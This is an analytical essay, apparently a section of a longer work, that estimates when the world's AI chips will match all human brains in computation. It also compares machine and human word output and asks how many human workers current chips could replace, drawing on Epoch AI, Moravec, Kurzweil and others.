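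General-purpose computers accounted for only 3% of the world's computation in 2007, down from 40% in 1986. Vipul Naik, who compiled notes on the subject for MIRI in 2014, pointed out that special-purpose chips can't really do jobs they weren't designed for. Most of the 2007 total was therefore useless for imitating a brain. Personal computers held 66% of the general-purpose capacity, game consoles 25%, and supercomputers, the machines Moravec wrote about most, 0.03%.

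Naik also guessed that all the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s at full capacity, but actually performed 10^20 to 10^22. According to one estimate he cites, personal computers used 6 to 9% of their capacity. The low end of his range for capacity roughly matches the result of extending the growth that Hilbert and López measured to 2014. The high end is a hundred times higher, and he gave no calculation to support it.

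AI Impacts objected that nobody could have afforded that many computers. At $3 for a billion FLOP/s, with hardware lasting three years, 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of the world's economic output. AI Impacts instead assumed that the world spent $300 billion to $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2015, which would buy 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It added the purchases of the two previous years, made sure the answer was no lower than Hilbert and López's total for 2007, and estimated 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015.

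This implies that the world's computing grew by at most 25% a year after 2007, compared with more than 60% before. AI Impacts found the slowdown surprising, but the likely explanation is that it used too high a price for computing. The AMD graphics card that sold for $379 in 2009 cost about 14 cents per billion FLOP/s, a twentieth of the price AI Impacts used for 2015. At 14 cents, 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost less than 1% of world output. The objection still applies to the top of Naik's range, which would have cost more than half of world output. AI Impacts has since marked its page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015.

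The comparison with brains also depends heavily on the estimate for a single brain. Using a median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, AI Impacts concluded that all the world's hardware could run 200 to 1,500 human minds. With the most favourable combination of estimates, it got 50 million.

### Kurzweil's date for $1,000 of computing

Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy as much computation as all human brains put together. In his 2005 book he assumed 10^16 calculations a second per brain and rounded the population up to 10 billion, for a total of 10^26 calculations a second. In 1999 he had expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2050, and in 2005 he changed the date to the mid-2040s.

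This is a much harder target than the Moravecian transition. If one household's computer equalled all of humanity, the world's machines together would have passed humanity long before, because there would be a great many such computers. Kurzweil worked out that earlier date too. He expected the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on computing by about 2030, when $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second. A year's purchases would then come to

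($10^12 ÷ $10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations a second

so new machines would match all living brains every year from the early 2030s.

Spending has risen sooner than he predicted, but the price of computation has fallen less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, several years ahead of his schedule. The best value Epoch AI found among AI chips, Google's TPU v6e, provides only about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations a second for $1,000. This figure uses the price Google pays its supplier, so ordinary buyers get less.

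Reaching 10^26 from there requires a roughly 200-billion-fold improvement. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's chips became 37 times more cost-effective between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, or roughly 50% a year. At that rate, $1,000 of computation would match all human brains around 2090. Kurzweil expected the improvement to speed up, and a date in the 2040s requires that, because no steady rate close to the recent one is fast enough.

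### Counting AI chips

The most detailed recent count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The researchers estimate sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. They then convert each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its top speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count omits smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract scrapped chips, though old chips make up little of the total because sales are growing so fast.

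By this count, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use. With a six-month delay, the estimate falls to 12 million.

Growth has slowed since 2023 but is still very fast by the standards of most industries. Epoch AI earlier estimated that quarterly sales of computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the rush after ChatGPT, when sales grew about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI has since put the rate from 2024 onwards at about 2.5-fold a year. The rate may be falling further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and customers could have been waiting for Nvidia's next chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts total capacity in late 2026 at 2.6 times that of a year earlier.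 It also reports that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That was a tenth of everything the five companies had sold by the end of 2025.

These figures leave out phones, laptops, consoles and ordinary servers. *the singularity* (2025), a blog post, guesses that all artificial computation in mid-2025 was equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch's figures imply that AI chips made up about 12 million H100-equivalents then, so the other devices might have held more than half of the total. Including them would make the transition at most a year earlier, and probably less, because sales of phones and laptops grow much more slowly than sales of AI chips.

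The same post compares machines with the whole biosphere, counting each letter of DNA that a dividing cell copies as about ten bit operations. By this count, life on Earth does 3 × 10^29 bit operations a second, 50,000 times as many as all machines. That does not mean it does more thinking. As with estimates for a single brain, the total depends on which physical events one counts.

Much of the machines' computation has little to do with thinking either. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Google, used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Some of the other chips run the software that selects which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram.

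### Estimating the total from electricity

Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* starts from electricity instead of chips. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev had ranked civilisations by the power they command, and Sharma asks how much computation each level of power could support:

C = f × P × η

Here P is a civilisation's total power in watts, f is the fraction it spends on computing, and η is the number of operations its computers do per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so the result is in operations per second.

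For 2024, Sharma begins with the 415 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. He divides by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads, assumes that AI accounted for 5 to 30% of the remainder, and takes η as 10^12 FLOP per joule:

4.7 × 10^10 ÷ 1.3 × (0.05 to 0.30) × 10^12 = 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Sharma's range of 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s is equivalent to 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at his central value of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. Epoch's figures imply about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is well inside that range. The two methods share very little data, so their agreement is decent evidence that the machine total for 2024 is about right.

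Sharma describes his η as the efficiency of chips in real use, after losses, but it looks more like their efficiency at top speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that 15 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and a data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips. At that rate, data centres would perform roughly 0.75 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, even if every chip ran at full speed. His total is therefore closer to the machines' maximum capacity than to the computation they actually performed.

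His figure for 2030 doesn't follow from his formula. He takes a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours, an average of 1.08 × 10^11 watts, and moves AI's share towards the top of its range. With a share of 30% and the same efficiency as before:

1.08 × 10^11 ÷ 1.3 × 0.30 × 10^12 = 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s

At 10^16 per brain, this is 2.5 million brain-equivalents, while Sharma gives 10 to 100 million. Elsewhere he assumes AI's share could reach 60% by 2030, but that only doubles the result to 5 million. Without better chips, the result falls within his range only at his lowest value for the brain, 10^15, which gives 25 to 50 million. He also writes that the world already had tens of millions of brain-equivalents in 2025, although his midpoint for 2024 is about one million.

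The larger problem is that chips change. At the end of 2025, companies already owned AI chips with a combined 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the formula gives for 2030.

Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine thought, because society devotes so little of its energy to computing. Yet if the world's entire energy supply of 2 × 10^13 watts went to computers at his 2026 efficiency, they would provide 2 billion brain-equivalents at his central value, a quarter of the number of people. On those assumptions, efficiency has to improve before the transition is possible. He considers three efficiencies for 2035. Supplying one brain-equivalent to each of 10 billion people would take half of the world's energy at 10^13 FLOP per joule, 5% at 10^14 and 0.5% at 10^15.

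### When the totals would cross

If the machine total keeps growing at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

years = ln(human total ÷ machine total) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the human total is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or 410 times the 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the chip total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will match the human total after about six and a half years (ln 410 / ln 2.5), in the middle of 2032.

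The table repeats the calculation for other values. It uses Epoch's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each and assumes that all of them run at top speed. The dates are the author's arithmetic, not Epoch's forecasts. Epoch's older estimate of growth is 3.3-fold, and its newer one is 2.5-fold. The slowest rate, 1.5-fold, shows what happens if the boom fades.

| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents needed | Growing 3.3-fold a year | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 1.5-fold a year |
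|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 820 million | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 8.2 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2040 |
| 10^16 (Sharma) | 82 billion | 2033 | 2035 | 2046 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith's unlikely upper end) | 8.2 million billion | 2042 | 2047 | 2074 |

A tenfold change in the brain figure moves the date by only 1.9 years at the fastest of these growth rates and 2.5 years at the middle one. A hundredfold change moves it by four or five years, as long as growth stays that fast. If the brain figure is the 10^12 that Moravec used in the 1970s, AI chips overtook humanity in early 2025.

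The transition date depends much more on the growth rate than on the estimate of the brain's computation. For a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s, slowing growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year delays the transition by about eight years. At 2.5-fold growth, the brain estimate would have to be about two thousand times higher to cause the same delay. The estimate matters more when growth is slower. At 1.5-fold, each tenfold increase in it delays the transition by nearly six years.

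Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Using this slower rate delays the date for 10^15 only until 2033.

If machine computation grows 2.5-fold a year, the other inputs have little effect on the date of the transition. If chips average 40% of their top speed, it comes one year later. Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones doubles the machine total and brings the date forward by nine months. An extra 1.5 billion people would delay it by about two months.

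### Memory bandwidth

Moving data often limits computers more than arithmetic does, so the total can also be calculated for memory bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can read from memory each second. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold since 2022 had a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, about 300,000 times the world's internet traffic, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year. One source of uncertainty is which versions of some chips customers bought, but Epoch AI calculates that this alone would move the total only between 68 and 75 million terabytes a second.

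There is no standard bandwidth figure for a brain, but counts of spikes can supply a rough one. In Carlsmith's estimate, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. Suppose that a computer imitating a brain has to read one byte for each of them, to look up the strength of the connection. A brain then corresponds to 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second, and the same formula gives these dates, which are again the author's arithmetic:

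| Bytes per second per brain | Brains matched by AI chips, end of 2025 | Growing 4.1-fold a year | Growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7 million | 2031 | 2033 |
| 10^14 | 700,000 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 10^15 | 70,000 | 2034 | 2038 |

These dates are close to the ones for arithmetic, but they don't confirm them, because both calculations extrapolate sales of the same chips.

The one-byte assumption probably understates what machines can do. A chip that serves a hundred conversations at once can read a parameter from memory once and use it a hundred times. It can also keep some data beside the processor, where it can be read much faster. Christiano's comparison, in which a V100 moves data faster than a brain does, would put the transition earlier. However, a brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse itself and never has to fetch it, so the figure reflects how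 hard it is for a computer to imitate a brain more than what the brain does.

Epoch AI has since combined arithmetic, memory and the links between chips into a single index of how well hardware runs trained models. For AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, it reports that capacity measured by this index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who cares about useful work would choose the higher rate, but would then need the brain's score on the index, which nobody knows.

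### Electricity, money and idle machines

All these dates assume that growth continues, but the limited supply of electricity makes that doubtful for the higher estimates of the brain's computation. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent uses about 550 watts. Doubling that to include the rest of the data centre gives 1.1 kilowatts. The world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity.

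| FLOP/s per brain | Power needed to match humanity with B300s | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.9 terawatts | A quarter of the world's electricity |
| 10^15 | 9 terawatts | Over two and a half times the world's electricity |
| 10^16 | 90 terawatts | Over four times all the energy people use |
| 10^21 | 9 million terawatts | About 50 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |

All human brains together run on about 0.16 terawatts.

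Better chips will reduce these amounts, but more slowly than sales are growing. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, needs about 1,270 watts to do the work of one H100, compared with 550 for the B300 and about 410 for Google's TPU v7. If efficiency keeps tripling every five years or so, matching humanity at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain in 2032 would still take about 2 terawatts, more than half the electricity the world now generates.

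The IEA's projection implies much slower growth. If AI gets 60% of the electricity that data centres use in 2030, and chips are three times as efficient by then, there will be enough power for about 180 million H100-equivalents. That is nine times the stock at the end of 2025, or growth of about 1.5-fold a year, the slowest rate in the table of crossing dates. Either the IEA is badly underestimating demand or growth is about to drop sharply. An underestimate is quite possible, given how many chips owners have ordered, and in December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power was less of an obstacle in America than most people think. But Epoch AI was writing about the next few years, not a several-hundredfold increase.

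In the short term, chip manufacturing is the tighter limit. Epoch AI identified high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, as the bottlenecks of 2025. AI chips used more than 90% of that year's high-speed memory, and prices jumped in early 2026. By May, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Bigger data centres also take longer to build, so companies have to commit money further ahead.

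Idle capacity could in principle make up some of the shortage, since most personal computers and phones are idle most of the time. But they are scattered, slow and short of memory, and running a phone at full speed quickly drains its battery. AI chips have much less idle capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that demand for running models is on course to exceed capacity, particularly for agents, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026.

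A shortage of money will probably end the present growth before a shortage of electricity does. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so capacity can grow 2.5-fold a year only if annual spending almost doubles. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $50 trillion in 2032, which is over 40% of the world's current annual output. AI Impacts made the same kind of objection to Naik, but this version uses current prices. Epoch AI also doubts that the leading AI companies can keep quadrupling their computing power unless AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

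Suppose instead that capacity grows as expected in 2026 and that spending then stays level, while chips keep improving by 30% a year. Ignoring the chips that wear out, machines would pass humanity around 2034 if a brain is equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s, around 2042 at 10^15 and around 2051 at 10^16. The end of the boom would therefore delay the crossing by only about four years on Moravec's estimate of the brain, but by ten on Carlsmith's. A tenfold difference between brain estimates, which hardly affects the date if the number of chips keeps multiplying, would shift it by nearly nine years.

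## Comparing machine and human output in words and working hours

By one count, machines overtook humanity in word output in mid-2026, years before most estimated dates for overtaking it in total computation. Counting output avoids having to guess how many operations a brain performs, but it still requires deciding which words to count.

In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all people on Earth about 100 trillion, according to Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025). Thompson (2026), who runs the website LifeArchitect, estimated that people speak and write about 176 trillion tokens a day. He forecast that the world's AI models would together pass that total by June 2026, and a single company by January 2027.

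### How much people say and write

Thompson's human figure is a simple product:

16,000 words a day × 1.33 tokens per word × 8.3 billion people = about 176 trillion tokens a day

About 13,000 of those words are speech. The number comes from a 2024 study that pooled recordings of 2,197 people in daily life. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* gives the study's average as 12,792 words a day, with a standard deviation of 9,154, so some people talk several times as much as others. Thompson adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing without giving a source.

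With that many participants, chance could move the average by only a few hundred words. Selection is a bigger worry, because the participants didn't represent the world's population and Thompson applies their average to everyone, including babies. But the human figure doesn't need to be very accurate. If machine output grows tenfold a year, as Thompson assumes, a 30% error in the human figure moves the crossing by about six weeks.

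### How much the models write

Thompson's estimates imply that all models together wrote about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. If that output grew tenfold a year, it would reach 176 trillion tokens a day about five and a half months later, in June 2026.

China's daily token "calls" reached 140 trillion in March, according to Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) describes tokens as what a model processes when it handles a prompt or generates a response, so the total includes text the models read. In June, Thompson (2026), in *The sky is massive*, cited the figure as support for the forecast but mistakenly called it "total model output". Thompson otherwise counts both input and output as "calls" and assumes that a quarter of them are output. On that assumption, China's models wrote 35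 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the human total.

Liu's other figures were 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, noted that no independent data was available to verify them. But they are consistent with the official 2025 total in Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), which averages 58 trillion a day.

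Two official institutes' estimates for June 2026 differ by a factor of almost three. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) put daily use at about 500 trillion tokens, according to ITHome's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026). The China Centre for Information Industry Development (CCID) put it at over 175 trillion, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). CAICT also said that use had nearly quadrupled since December, which implies a December figure of at least 125 trillion. This is more than Liu's 100 trillion, so CAICT may be counting more kinds of use.

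China's stock of chips allows a rough check of these token counts. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that the country had 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s of AI computing capacity in June. If every token needs as much computation as one from DeepSeek-V3, 500 trillion tokens a day would use about 20% of that capacity and 175 trillion would use 7%. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips serving language models reach only 5 to 30% of their top speed. Even at 30%, 500 trillion tokens a day would occupy two-thirds of China's AI chips. That is possible, especially since many popular models are smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but it would leave little capacity for training.

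A provincial count also supports the lower figure. TMTPost's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿* reports that Jiangsu, a rich province near Shanghai, was using 450 trillion tokens a month by the end of October, or 15 trillion a day. Jiangsu has between 7 and 10% of the country's AI computing capacity, depending on how fast the national stock grew after June. If the rest of China used the same number of tokens per unit of capacity, the national total in October would be about 160 to 220 trillion a day. However, the province may count tokens differently from the national institutes.

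Companies' own disclosures have the same problem as China's statistics, because they usually give tokens processed. The last column applies Thompson's rule that a quarter of them are output:

| What was counted | Date | Tokens processed a day | Tokens written, at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, by CCID | June 2026 | Over 175 trillion | 44 trillion |
| China, by CAICT | June 2026 | About 500 trillion | 125 trillion |
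| Google | May 2026 | 107 trillion | 27 trillion |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 36 trillion | 9 trillion |

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so its token count overlaps with the others. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, reported that it processed more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. A year later it processed 252 trillion in a week, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). Google's total has grown more slowly, from 980 trillion a month in July 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about fourfold a year. Thompson's tenfold rate is between these two growth rates.

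This method puts the combined output of China and Google at 71 to 152 trillion tokens a day. For the total to reach 176 trillion in June, everyone else would have had to generate another 24 to 105 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone generated about 19 trillion a day in late 2025, so the forecast is plausible with CAICT's figure. With CCID's figure, the crossing probably came later, if it has happened at all.

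### Text that models read, repeat or never show

The assumption that a quarter of tokens are output has a weak basis. Thompson supports a similar ratio for Google by comparing Google's total with the number of tokens generated by a different company, OpenAI. He also says that coding and other work by agents involves a higher share of reading.

The share of tokens that are read rather than written can be much higher. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites a test in which AI agents spent eight hours on research problems. On average, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000, so its output was 1.7% of the total. If all the tokens in CAICT's count came from work like this, China's models would have written only 8.5 trillion tokens a day in June.

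Agents read so much partly because they keep rereading the same text. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives this as a reason for rising demand. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its record of the job. If it reads the whole record at every step, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. That adds up to about 5 million tokens, fifty times the length of the record.

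This makes individual totals hard to interpret. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or 20 billion a day. That is as many tokens as 940,000 people say and write in a day, but if only 1.7% were output, the equivalent falls to 16,000 people. Some tokens don't represent words. An analyst told Global Times that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article.

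Hidden reasoning also inflates the machine side. Reasoning models generate long working notes before they answer, and by Thompson's account they use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question, but his total for humanity leaves out thinking. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute. If everyone thought in words at that speed for 16 waking hours, humanity would produce about 4 quadrillion tokens a day, 23 times Thompson's figure. Nobody knows how much thought takes the form of words, so this is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

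A fair comparison would count the same things for machines and people. One option is to count only text meant for somebody else, which excludes models' private reasoning and most of what agents write to themselves, but no company or government publishes that number. The other is to count everything taken in as well as everything produced. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* triples the number of spoken words to include those a person hears, which gives 51,000 tokens per person per day, or about 420 trillion for everyone, excluding reading. China and Google processed between 280 and 610 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026, so machines roughly matched people by this measure, though much of the machine total was the same text read again.

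### Counting digital workers

Working hours are a better measure of usefulness than words, because a long answer can be worthless. A labour count is an estimate of how many people the installed chips could replace on tasks that AI can already do.

Milkweed starts from tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, in which people and models attempted the same software tasks. The calculation has four steps:

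1. About $80 worth of tokens did work that took people 13 hours, so an hour of expert labour costs about $6 in tokens.
2. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so half an hour of H100 time replaces an hour of labour.
3. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia at the end of 2024, which could do the work of 8 million people at any moment.
4. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so the chips could replace roughly 1% of them, even if AI could do everything they do.

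Step 2 is the least reliable. Other companies rented out H100s for much less than Amazon did, and $6 would have bought two or three hours from them, which would make the chips equal to far fewer people. But token prices include the AI company's profit, so the work probably took less chip time than $6 would buy. The last step also compares chips that run nonstop with people who work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Over a year, 8 million workers who never stopped would do as much as 35 million full-time employees, or 3.5% of knowledge workers.

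Half an H100 provides about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at top speed, which falls between Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures for the brain. This is a coincidence, because Milkweed derived the half-H100 figure from prices, and it will fall as models get cheaper to run.

Epoch AI's estimate covers only OpenAI in late 2025 and starts with the number of tokens the company could generate. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

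The number of workers then depends on how many tokens equal a day's work:

| Assumption | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A token is worth as much as a token of human thought, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| An hour of human work takes GPT-5 100,000 to 1 million tokens, as in METR's tests | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined the two to get 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computation by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, which gives about 100,000 workers. That is 70 times fewer than 7 million, although the article says 500 times. The gap fits the evidence from DeepSeek-V3 that some of the brain's work takes much less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

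01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) arrives at a similar figure, about 7 million, but for the whole world in early 2026 and on quite different assumptions. It assumes that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second without a pause. That is 12 times the speed of human thought in Epoch AI's calculation.

Estimates of how much human labour machines could match are rising fast. Milkweed expected the chips to be able to cover 10% of knowledge work in 2026 and all of it in 2027 if the cost of running models kept falling at least tenfold a year. The cost has fallen that quickly so far. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents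 at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones.

However, customers tend to move to more capable models. The average price of Chinese models nearly doubled in 2026, according to CAICT, even though older abilities kept getting cheaper. If companies keep moving to larger models, the number of workers a chip can replace will grow more slowly than the 13-fold figure suggests.

All these counts also depend on having enough suitable work that divides neatly among millions of agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. This is evidence that people try to hand over long jobs, but it doesn't show that the agent finished them.

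### A growth model based on the paradox

Labour counts mostly leave out physical work, where Moravec's paradox predicts that machines will struggle. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, tries to include it. He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which machines can do any job given enough computation:

work done on a task = hours of human labour + (computation used ÷ α)

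Here α is the amount of computation that replaces one hour of human labour. Machines can take over a task completely when the economy has more computation than α times the hours people work on that task. In Restrepo's model, this eventually happens to all essential work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Bara accounts for Moravec's paradox by giving physical work a much higher α. In his example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. The economy needs 10^9 hours of each a year and starts with 10^22 FLOP a year, which grows by about 22% annually. Automating the cognitive work takes 10^23 FLOP a year, which the economy reaches after 11.5 years. Automating the physical work takes 10^30 FLOP a year, which the economy reaches after 92 years.

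An hour has 3,600 seconds, so his assumptions are equivalent to these speeds:

| Kind of work | FLOP per hour | FLOP/s | Compared with 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 36,000 times less |
| Physical | 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^17 | 280 times more |

The cognitive figure is far too low. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 can write about 1,000 words with 10^14 FLOP, while GPT-5 needed at least 10^16 FLOP to do an hour of human work in METR's tests. Bara may have mixed up his units. He says in his introduction that reasoning takes 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP/s, which is at least 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP an hour.

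The physical figure lies within the range Carlsmith considered possible for a brain, but a brain does both kinds of work. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for everything a person does, it is also enough for physical work such as moving furniture. The kitchen-robot model π0 runs on about 10^13 FLOP/s, though it can't yet do most of what a person can.

The largest error is in the starting stock of computation. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI capacity as 10^22 FLOP per second, close to Epoch AI's count, but his example uses 10^22 FLOP per year. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Over the roughly 32 million seconds in a year, they could do about 6 × 10^29 FLOP at full speed, which is 60 million times his starting stock and already far more than all the cognitive work in his example requires.

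The table shows when physical work becomes automatable as each correction is added to the ones above it:

| Assumptions | Growth of 22% a year | Growth of 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's own | 92 years | 20 years |
| Measured stock of chips | 2.3 years | 6 months |
| 3.5 billion workers | 47 years | 10 years |
| 10^15 FLOP/s for physical work | 18 years | 4 years |

Correcting the stock alone brings the date forward by about 90 years. The third row is needed because Bara's 10^9 hours a year equal the work of only 500,000 people. The last two rows are based on all 3.5 billion of the world's workers doing physical work for 2,000 hours a year. If only half of them did, the dates would be about three and a half years earlier at the slower growth rate and nine months earlier at the faster one.

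Replacing 10^15 with π0's 10^13 FLOP/s implies that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run enough robot models to cover every working hour in the world, with capacity to spare. Yet robots haven't taken over those jobs, because the models aren't good enough and the robots don't exist. Bara's equation accounts only for computation, not for model quality or the supply of robots, so it can't predict when physical work will be automated, even with the right numbers.

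Bara proves that if some essential physical work can never be automated, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computation the economy has. His proof uses a standard production function in which physical work always earns the same share, β. The size of labour's share therefore depends on the value he assumes for β. He sets it at one half in his example, so labour's share also ends up at one half.

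Bara also assumes that automating some physical work would take infinite computation, a much stronger claim than Moravec's paradox. Moravec thought seeing and moving took a great deal of computation, but a finite amount. If the requirement is finite, however large, and available computation keeps growing, Bara's model reaches the same outcome as Restrepo's, but later.
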